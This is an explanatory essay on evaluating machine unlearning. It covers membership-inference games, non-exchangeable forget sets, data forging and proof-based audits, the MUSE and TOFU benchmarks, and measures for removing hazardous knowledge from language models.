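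1. The original model drafts an answer.
2. The system compares how likely each word fragment of the draft is under the two models. It averages the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, or uses a related measure of the gap.
3. If the gap is below a cutoff, the user receives the draft.
4. If not, the system bans the content words in the draft and the original model tries again, up to three times. If every draft fails, the user receives the one with the smallest gap.

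Some unlearning methods produce a gap too small to be useful, so another round of training widens it, with a target average of 6. At that size, the forgotten answers are about 400 times less likely per word fragment under the unlearned model than under the original. The unlearned model is used only to detect what the original model should not say, not to write answers.

Tiwary and colleagues tested the system on TOFU, a set of questions about fictitious authors. The attacker saw only the answers and had to tell questions about forgotten authors from similar questions about authors who were never in the training data, using signs such as refusals and repetitive text. The leakage score is 1 if the attacker does no better than chance, as expected after retraining, and 0 if it separates the two groups perfectly.

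Adding the filter raised the average score over eleven unlearning methods from 0.753 to 0.993, in tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the largest of three forget sets. The answers also contained only about 7% of the facts they were supposed to leave out. By these measures, a system that still runs the original model is almost as good as a retrained one.

The true leak is probably larger than the scores suggest, because they count any AUC below 0.5 as perfect, even though an attacker could reverse its answers. When Tiwary and colleagues allowed for reversed answers in a separate analysis of a 3-billion-parameter model, every method's AUC differed from chance by 0.11 to 0.15. The filter also worked less well on MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and books. The average leakage score on news rose only from 0.769 to 0.833, while the share of facts the system recalled correctly from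 the retained data fell from 57% to 38%. Forgotten and retained texts had much in common there, so the filter blocked many answers it should have allowed.

Even a perfect filter would leave the forgotten data in the model. A white-box adversary would have the original model's parameters and could ignore the filter, so it would do at least as well as against a model with no unlearning. Tiwary and colleagues acknowledge that someone who obtained the parameters might use the widened gap to extract the data that users had asked to delete. They assume the parameters stay secret and advise against using the method for models that anyone can download.

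This also weakens the evidence the company would offer its users. The gap between the two models separates deleted data from retained data almost perfectly, with an average AUC of 0.997 in the main test, but it shows only that the company changed the second model. The first model, which generates the answers, still retains everything it learned from the deleted data.

### One model in use

Even if none of these problems arises and the hospital's algorithm removes the forget set's influence in the game, the result is an average over random splits and many training runs. The hospital, however, has one model and one particular group of patients who withdrew.

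An algorithm can have a near-zero advantage on average and still fail completely in one run. Suppose a software fault makes it skip the unlearning once in every 100 runs. Even if attacks had an advantage of 0.4 against a model with no unlearning, the fault would add only about 0.004 to the average advantage, too little for most experiments to detect. But if the fault occurred when the hospital ran the algorithm, all the withdrawn scans would still be in the model. The hospital might also have used different settings from those in the test, or never have run the algorithm at all.

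Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that inspecting a model cannot, even in principle, show whether an example has been removed, because training with and without that example can lead to the same parameters.

The argument starts from how models learn. Each training step takes a small batch of examples, works out how each one would change the parameters, and applies the average change. Suppose a model has one parameter, and the three scans in a batch would change it by 2, 4 and 9. The average is 5. If the third scan belongs to a patient who withdrew, the hospital can look for three other scans that would change the parameter by 4, 5 and 6. The average is again 5, so the step produces the same parameter value without the withdrawn scan.

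A dishonest hospital could use this to fake unlearning. Suppose a regulator asks for a training log that records the batch used in each step and the parameters before and after it. The regulator repeats some of the steps and accepts the log if the results match within a small tolerance, which is necessary because computers round numbers differently. The hospital takes its original log, finds every batch that contains a withdrawn scan, and replaces it with another batch that has nearly the same effect. The new log describes a valid training run without the withdrawn scans that ends with exactly the model the hospital already had.

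Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*. They conclude that there is "no universally verifiable unlearning property of the weights", and that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure. A company that claims to have unlearned data therefore has to show both that its procedure removes the data's influence and that it ran the procedure. They apply this to certified methods too, since a certificate is worthless if the company ran a different procedure.

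The argument is convincing against definitions of unlearning based on a single set of parameters. Thudi and colleagues also say that it invalidates approximate unlearning as a whole, which seems too strong. A model that can be reached without the withdrawn scans may still be very unlikely to result from ordinary retraining. Thudi and colleagues can make the probabilities match, but only by choosing batches in an unusual way that favours the forged ones. The unlearning game compares distributions of models, so an adversary still has a large advantage against an algorithm that does nothing, however good the algorithm's forged log is.

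The forged log does undermine evidence about the single model in use. If an attack suggested that a scan was in the training data, the hospital could respond with a log that doesn't include it. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes forging as a way to refute membership claims.

How easy forging is remains in dispute. Dixit (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, studies the set of all possible examples whose effect on the parameters is within a given tolerance of the target's. Under mild assumptions, the size of this set shrinks at least roughly like

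$$\text{tolerance}^{(d - r)/2}$$

where d is the number of values that describe an example and r is the number of directions in which an example can change with little effect on the training step. If the tolerance is 0.01 and d − r is 20, this is 10⁻²⁰, so a random example would almost never work. Dixit concludes that regulators can in principle detect false claims of unlearning. This is reassuring if the hospital has to pick its replacements from existing scans. It is less so if the hospital can make up new ones, because a deliberate search can find things that random sampling would miss.

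A stricter alternative is to make the company prove that it ran the procedure. *zkUnlearner* (2025) does this with zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a computation was correct without revealing its input data. It includes defences against two known ways of forging, in which the company either manipulates the random choice of batches or replaces each forgotten example with the most similar one from the same class.

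Such a proof would show that the hospital ran the unlearning procedure, which the game can't do, but the game is still needed to show that the procedure usually works. A hospital could prove that it took 100 steps of gradient ascent, and the scans might still be easy to detect. Neither the proof nor the game rules out an unlucky run or an unusual group of patients.

### When indistinguishability may be enough

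Defenders of the game can reply that meeting most of these objections would give people more than they are owed. Tu and colleagues favour tests based on membership attacks because these attacks directly measure leaks of private information, which the researchers regard as a primary concern of unlearning. A patient who withdraws a scan usually wants to stop others from learning something about her. If no one who might try can tell her scan from one the hospital never used, it is hard to say how the model still harms her.

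On this view, a constant model protects the patients, even though it is useless to the hospital. General patterns don't harm a patient either, since the model would treat her the same way if she had never been a patient there. Differences between the unlearned model and a retrained one matter only if they reveal something about the forget set. Even an encrypted copy of her data is harmless to her as long as nobody can ever read it.

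This is a strong reply when the adversary in the game resembles the people the patient is worried about. With the encrypted copy and the filtered model, someone inside the organisation can read the data, but the game doesn't include that person as an adversary. The patient may trust strangers on the internet more than she trusts the hospital, or worry about who will own its computers in ten years. The evaluator could include some of these people by giving the adversary the parameters, the original model or the key. Retraining would then also fail if the hospital had kept the original model, so a good score would require the hospital to delete its old copies too.

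The reply also works only for privacy. If the hospital has to remove 5,000 scans because a faulty machine produced them, it has to test whether its diagnoses still contain the machine's errors. Nobody needs protection from an attacker in this case.

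## Forget sets chosen by topic, author or date

An adversary has no advantage against retraining in the game because the evaluator splits the data at random. Before training, every example is as likely to land in the forget set as in the test set, so nothing about the example itself reveals which set it came from. Statisticians call such sets *exchangeable*. But people who ask for deletion don't pick their data at random. They ask a company to remove one author's books, a newspaper's articles from a certain year, or everything about one person, and there may be no unseen texts of the same kind to compare these with.

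### All the cats against a random sample

Suppose an evaluator has 1,100 photographs in ten equally common classes and sets aside 100 at random as the test set. About 10 of these are cats. The other 1,000 photographs are the training data, and the forget set is every cat among them, about 100. The forget and test sets are equal in size, as the game requires.

The adversary can now ignore the model and answer "forget set" if the oracle returns a cat and "test set" otherwise. It answers "test set" 90% of the time when the oracle holds the test set and never when the oracle holds the forget set. Its advantage is therefore 0.9 against any model, so even retraining has a Quality of at most 0.1. A second oracle call raises the advantage to 0.99.

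The game is no fairer when the adversary looks at the model. A model retrained without cats can't recognise them, so its confidence in the correct label is close to zero on the whole forget set and high on most of the test set. Perfect unlearning therefore produces a pattern that would be a sign of clumsy unlearning if the forget set had been chosen at random.

Tu and colleagues admit that non-uniform splits lead to "the breakdown of our theoretical results", and give the removal of a whole class as the classic example. They name both zero grounding and the limit for certified removal. What is left of the limit follows from its proof, which replaces the unlearned model with a retrained one twice, at a cost of at most τ each time. Without zero grounding, this gives only

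$$\left|\mathrm{Adv}(\mathcal{A}, \mathrm{UL}) - \mathrm{Adv}(\mathcal{A}, \mathrm{RETRAIN})\right| \le 2\tau$$

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, 2τ is about 0.10. An adversary with an advantage of 0.9 against retraining therefore has an advantage of at least 0.8 against the certified method. A tighter certificate brings the method's score closer to retraining's, which is very poor.

The admission is slightly broader than necessary, because both results hold as long as each split is as likely as the same split with its two groups swapped. An evaluator can therefore choose the topics, as long as a coin toss decides which group is the forget set.

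An adversary may be able to tell the forget set from the test set even when each example is equally likely to land in either. Suppose there are 200 authors with 20 texts each. The evaluator uses all the texts by one random author as the forget set and 20 random texts by other authors as the test set. Each text has an equal chance of being in either set, but an adversary can call the oracle twice and answer "forget set" if both texts have the same author, which gives it an advantage of about 0.95 against retraining. Even one call may be enough, because the retrained model has learned from other texts by the authors in the test set and from none by the forgotten author. To make the two sets symmetric, the evaluator has to use all the texts by a second author as the test set.

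An evaluator could still run a SWAP test on the cats and the random sample, and retraining would score zero. But in the second half of the test, the evaluator would train a model on the random sample and then unlearn that sample. The score would therefore average how well the method removes a class with how well it removes 100 mixed photographs, and removing the mixed photographs is probably much easier.

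Comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one doesn't require a matching test set. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) develops separate methods for removing random samples and whole classes, both meant to produce predictions similar to a retrained model's.

### Guessing membership without the model

The same problem has spoiled many tests of membership attacks on language models. Model developers seldom hold out a random part of the training data, so researchers collect the non-members afterwards, often from a later period. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tried to separate members from non-members in eight such datasets without using any trained model, and they beat the best published attack on all eight. Results for four of the datasets follow, given as the true-positive rate (TPR)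 at a fixed false-positive rate (FPR) or as the AUC.

| Dataset | Members and non-members | Measure | Best attack on a model | Without a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 and after 2022 | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books that GPT-3 had memorised and books first published in 2023 or later | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| arXiv | Papers from before March 2023 and from March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
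| LAION-MI | Image captions in English and captions translated into English | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |

Das and colleagues used crude methods. For Wikipedia and the books, they trained a *bag-of-words* classifier, which uses the words in a text but not their order. For the arXiv papers, they guessed "member" if a paper cited nothing from 2022 or later. On BookMIA, the classifier still had an AUC of 0.803 when no author appeared in both its training and test data, so it wasn't just relying on the names of characters.

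If an evaluator used WikiMIA's old pages as the forget set and its new pages as the test set, the bag-of-words classifier would have an advantage of about 0.90 against retraining, which is as bad as in the cat example.

Choosing the non-members more carefully helps, but they can still differ noticeably from the members. In another of the eight datasets, the members were arXiv papers from February 2023 and the non-members were papers from March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", the name of a model released that month. LAION-MI uses captions selected to be hard to tell apart on average, but unusual captions still stood out, some of them because of stray Russian letters.

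Cleaning the data can also introduce a difference between members and non-members. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses the practice of deleting every non-member that overlaps with the training data. If a document has one copy in each set, this deletes only the non-member copy, so the remaining non-members contain fewer duplicated texts than the members do. The paper cites a case where a bag-of-words classifier had an AUC of 0.86 after such cleaning.

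When the sets can't be matched, an evaluator can at least measure how much they differ. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats the test on a model trained on neither set, and counts only how much more accurate the test is on the suspect model. This prevents false alarms, but subtracting a baseline on a single split can miss real leaks, as the toy case of six examples showed.

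### Attacks on language models before any unlearning

With these flaws removed, membership attacks on large language models look much weaker. Wang and colleagues found a way to get exchangeable sets from a finished training run. Developers shuffle the training data, so the texts a model processes before a given point come from the same distribution as those it processes afterwards. An evaluator can take a copy of the model saved at that point and use the earlier texts as members and the later ones as non-members.

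They applied this to open models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Classifiers without access to the model had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505, which suggests that the two sets were alike. Six published attacks had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, with a standard error of about 0.013, so none was significantly better than chance.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, got somewhat higher figures on OLMo 2, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality, until a bag-of-words classifier did no better than chance, with an average AUC of 0.50. The best of 18 attacks had an average AUC of 0.68. On text from pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the best attacks reached only about 0.6. The average was higher mainly because curated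 maths problems from later stages were much easier to detect. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two sets, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, more than twice the best attack's 0.18 margin over chance.

Some of the gap between 0.5 on Pythia and 0.6 on OLMo 2 may come from differences that a bag-of-words classifier can't detect. A random shuffle makes Wang and colleagues' sets alike, whereas Shi and colleagues' sets are alike only in the respects they chose to match.

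Neither study used the likelihood-ratio attack, which needs many shadow models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 shadow models to test the attack on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. After a single pass over the training data, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699 and did not rise or fall steadily with model size. Repeating the data clearly raised the AUC. A 44-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it.

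These baselines limit what the unlearning game can measure. If an attack's ROC curve is concave, the largest gap between its true-positive and false-positive rates is at most 2 × AUC − 1, which is 0.026 for an AUC of 0.513. A developer who left a Pythia model unchanged would therefore get a Quality of at least 0.974 against that attack, so a score of 0.98 would not show that a method had unlearned anything. The no-unlearning control, which is good practice for image classifiers, is essential here.

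An AUC of 0.699 allows a gap of up to 0.40, about equal to the control's advantage in Tu and colleagues' main experiment, so an informative test is possible in principle. But Hayes and colleagues used 128 shadow models per attack, and someone evaluating unlearning would also have to run the unlearning method on such models.

A model may still have something to forget when the baseline is near chance. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily an attacker could extract a text and how easily the membership attack detected it, so a model might reproduce a passage that the attack classifies as unseen.

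Strong adversaries, which pool evidence from many oracle calls, are more promising. As *Excess Separability* (2026) notes, detecting a whole dataset is much easier than detecting a single text. If an attack answers "forget set" for 51% of forgotten texts and 49% of unseen ones, and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 10,000 texts is right about 98% of the time. But pooling also makes exchangeable sets more important, because it magnifies a difference in subject or date just as much as a difference in membership. If the gap between 51% and 49% came from the texts' subjects, the adversary would do equally well against a retrained model.

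### How MUSE and TOFU score forgetting

The two best-known benchmarks for removing texts from language models avoid the weak baseline by fine-tuning a finished model on the texts to be forgotten. Both also train a reference model without those texts.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, test six properties of an unlearned model, including whether it can recite the forgotten text, whether it can answer questions about the content, and whether it is still useful. The property closest to the game is privacy leakage. The evaluator runs a membership attack based on the least likely words of each text, with the forget set as members and a holdout set as non-members, and compares the AUC with the one for the retrained model:

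$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

A good method scores close to zero. By the benchmark's convention, a large negative score means the method removed too little, and a large positive score means it raised the loss on the forget set too far. Only one of the eight methods tested avoided severe leakage.

If the two sets are exchangeable, the retrained model's AUC should be close to 0.5. Lee and colleagues concede in a footnote that the sets sometimes differ enough to shift this baseline. PrivLeak scores are then hard to compare, because they are divided by the baseline. A rise of 0.1 in the AUC gives a PrivLeak of 0.20 if the baseline is 0.5, but 0.125 if it is 0.8.

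In an extreme case, PrivLeak can miss a leak. Suppose the forgotten texts are simple, with losses between 1 and 2 under the retrained model, and the holdout texts are harder, with losses between 3 and 4. The attack separates the two sets perfectly. If an unlearning method leaves the forgotten texts with a loss of 0.5, the separation is still perfect, so the AUC doesn't change and PrivLeak is zero.

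This shouldn't happen with the news half of MUSE, which consists of BBC articles from after August 2023. Lee and colleagues divided them at random into forget, retain and holdout sets. According to *Unilogit* (2025), the dates ensure that the underlying model, Llama 2, had not already seen the articles. *GUARD* (2025) repeats a warning from earlier work that PrivLeak should be read with caution on this dataset because news depends on its date. Random division should balance the dates, so the warning seems more relevant when an evaluator replaces the holdout set with articles from another period.

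Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, take a different approach. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, then fine-tuned models on the result. The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. For each question q, the evaluator computes a *truth ratio*:

$$R = \frac{\text{average of } P(\text{wrong answer} \mid q)^{1/\text{length}}}{P(\text{paraphrased correct answer} \mid q)^{1/\text{length}}}$$

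The average is over five wrong answers, and the exponent stops long answers from looking unlikely merely because they are long. If the wrong answers average 0.1 and the correct one gets 0.4, the ratio is 0.25, so the model still rates the correct answer as more likely than the average wrong one.

The evaluator then computes the truth ratios on the forget set for both the unlearned and the retrained model, and compares their distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible ratio, the test compares the two models' shares of questions below that ratio, and it takes the largest difference. The *forget quality* is the test's p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) reports the p-value, while *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports its base-10 logarithm.

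A p-value is a poor measure of how much a model has forgotten, because it depends on the number of questions. Suppose the largest gap between the distributions is 0.2. With two forgotten authors there are 40 questions, and the p-value is about 0.4, which looks like good forgetting. With 20 authors there are 400 questions, and the same gap gives a p-value of about 0.0000002. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* found that forget quality also changed considerably depending on whether the comparison used the original answers or paraphrases.

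TOFU's strength is that the unlearned and retrained models answer the same questions, so the forgotten authors don't need to resemble any others. An evaluator could test the removal of all cats from a training set in the same way. But TOFU compares models, so an unlearning method can fail the test because of a harmless side effect. MUSE compares two sets of texts on each model and then compares the models, so it needs both a retrained model and a matching holdout set.

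In both benchmarks, the retrained model gets a perfect score because the evaluator compares it with itself. A second retraining with another random seed would probably score slightly differently. In the game, every adversary has zero advantage against a retrained model and no reference model is needed, but only if the sets are exchangeable.

### Held-out and planted texts

An evaluator can make the game valid for texts by randomly holding out documents of the same kind. MUSE's news articles already meet this condition. A SWAP test on them would exchange the forget and holdout sets, which would need to be equal in size. The test would take two rounds of fine-tuning, as MUSE does now, and one more round of unlearning than MUSE. Articles about the same event should be in the same set, since a model trained on one report of an election has learned a good deal about the others.

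An evaluator can't always draw a second set of texts from the same source as the forget set. The other half of MUSE, for example, uses the Harry Potter series as its forget set. In such cases, the evaluator can plant invented texts in the training data instead. TOFU's invented authors are almost suitable for this. The evaluator could generate 40 such authors in one batch, choose 20 at random for training and later unlearning, keep the other 20 as the test set, and then repeat the experiment with the two groups swapped.

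It is important to generate the forget set and the test set together. When Maini and colleagues used a simple prompt to invent their first 50 authors, GPT-4 gave most of them birth years in the 1970s and filled the book titles with words like "echoes" and "whispers". They then specified each author's birthplace, year of birth, genre and other details in advance, which made the results much more varied. If the forget set had come from one prompt and the test set from the other, a bag-of-words classifier might have separated them easily.

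Training twice is practical for fine-tuning but rarely for pre-training. An evaluator with only one pre-training run can take many texts and toss a coin to decide whether to plant each one in the training data. Retraining then scores zero on average but not in every run. By the earlier calculation, chance alone produces a gap of about 0.02 with 1,000 texts in each set, so a small leak would go unnoticed.

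Evaluators can test an unlearning method on planted texts, but the result may not hold for the book someone actually wants removed. The evaluator decides exactly how often an invented biography appears in the training data, whereas a real book may appear many times, in quotations, reviews and summaries.

### Removing an ability

Developers also use unlearning to make models less dangerous. They may want to remove any knowledge useful for making biological weapons, whichever documents it came from. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, adopt a distinction between *untraining*, which removes the influence of particular data, and *unlearning*, which removes a broader concept or behaviour. They consider TOFU and MUSE's news articles closer to untraining. WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity, is about unlearning in this broader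 sense. The Harry Potter books fall in between, since the passages all describe one fictional world.

The game measures only untraining, since it can't detect knowledge that the model would have learned just as well from the test set. Suppose a developer trains a model on a random half of 2,000 papers on dangerous viruses, then uses an unlearning method to remove that half. If the method removes every trace of which papers the model was trained on, its Quality is 1, even if the model can still explain how to make a virus more contagious.

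Retraining is also no longer the standard of success, because a model retrained without the papers might learn the same facts from textbooks in the retain set. The developer would want an unlearning method to remove those facts more thoroughly than retraining does.

TRIAGE is a way of evaluating this broader kind of unlearning, for use alongside tests of what the model can still answer. It examines how the unlearning changed the model internally, using three collections of text: the forget corpus, an *adjacent* corpus from the same field that the model should still know, and a *generic* corpus taken from Wikipedia. The procedure is as follows:

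1. For each parameter, the evaluator measures how strongly the loss on a corpus responds to a small change in that parameter, squares the result, and averages it over the corpus. This gives the model's sensitivity profile for that corpus.
2. The evaluator does this before and after unlearning and computes the percentage change in the profile.
3. The change on the forget corpus minus the change on the adjacent corpus is the *adjacency gap*. A positive gap means that the unlearning affected its target more than it affected related knowledge.

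Ataee and Triantafillou use the changes to sort methods into four classes. A method is a *no-op* if every profile changes by less than 1.5%, and *globally destructive* if generic text changes about as much as the target field. Otherwise, it is *partially localized* if the adjacency gap is positive and *collateral dominant* if not. They applied this classification to 12 methods and four language models. The table gives some results for removing hazardous knowledge from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with 95% confidence intervals for the first two corpora.

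| Method | Forget corpus | Adjacent corpus | Generic corpus | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | 0.03% ± 0.00 | 0.03% ± 0.00 | 0.21% | No-op |
| RMU | 7.05% ± 0.32 | 6.04% ± 1.19 | 0.24% | Partially localized |
| Adaptive-RMU | 6.43% ± 0.18 | 6.62% ± 1.11 | 0.50% | Collateral dominant |

RMU disrupts the model's internal activations on hazardous text, and Adaptive-RMU is a variant of it. The two are in different classes, but the difference may be noise, because their adjacency gaps are 1.0 and −0.2 percentage points and the uncertainty for the adjacent corpus alone is more than one point. "Partially localized" is also a generous description of RMU. RMU raised *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a factor of about 10,000 on the forget corpus, but it also raised it by a factor of about 100 on the adjacent one, enough damage that the model would be of little help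 to a biology student.

The no-op result is more useful. ATU hardly changed the model, so if ATU did well on a test of behaviour, an evaluator would have good reason to suspect that the knowledge was still there. But a large change doesn't prove removal either, as Ataee and Triantafillou acknowledge. In one study they cite, a single step of further training restored supposedly forgotten knowledge. An evaluator therefore also has to try to restore a dangerous ability to find out whether it is gone.
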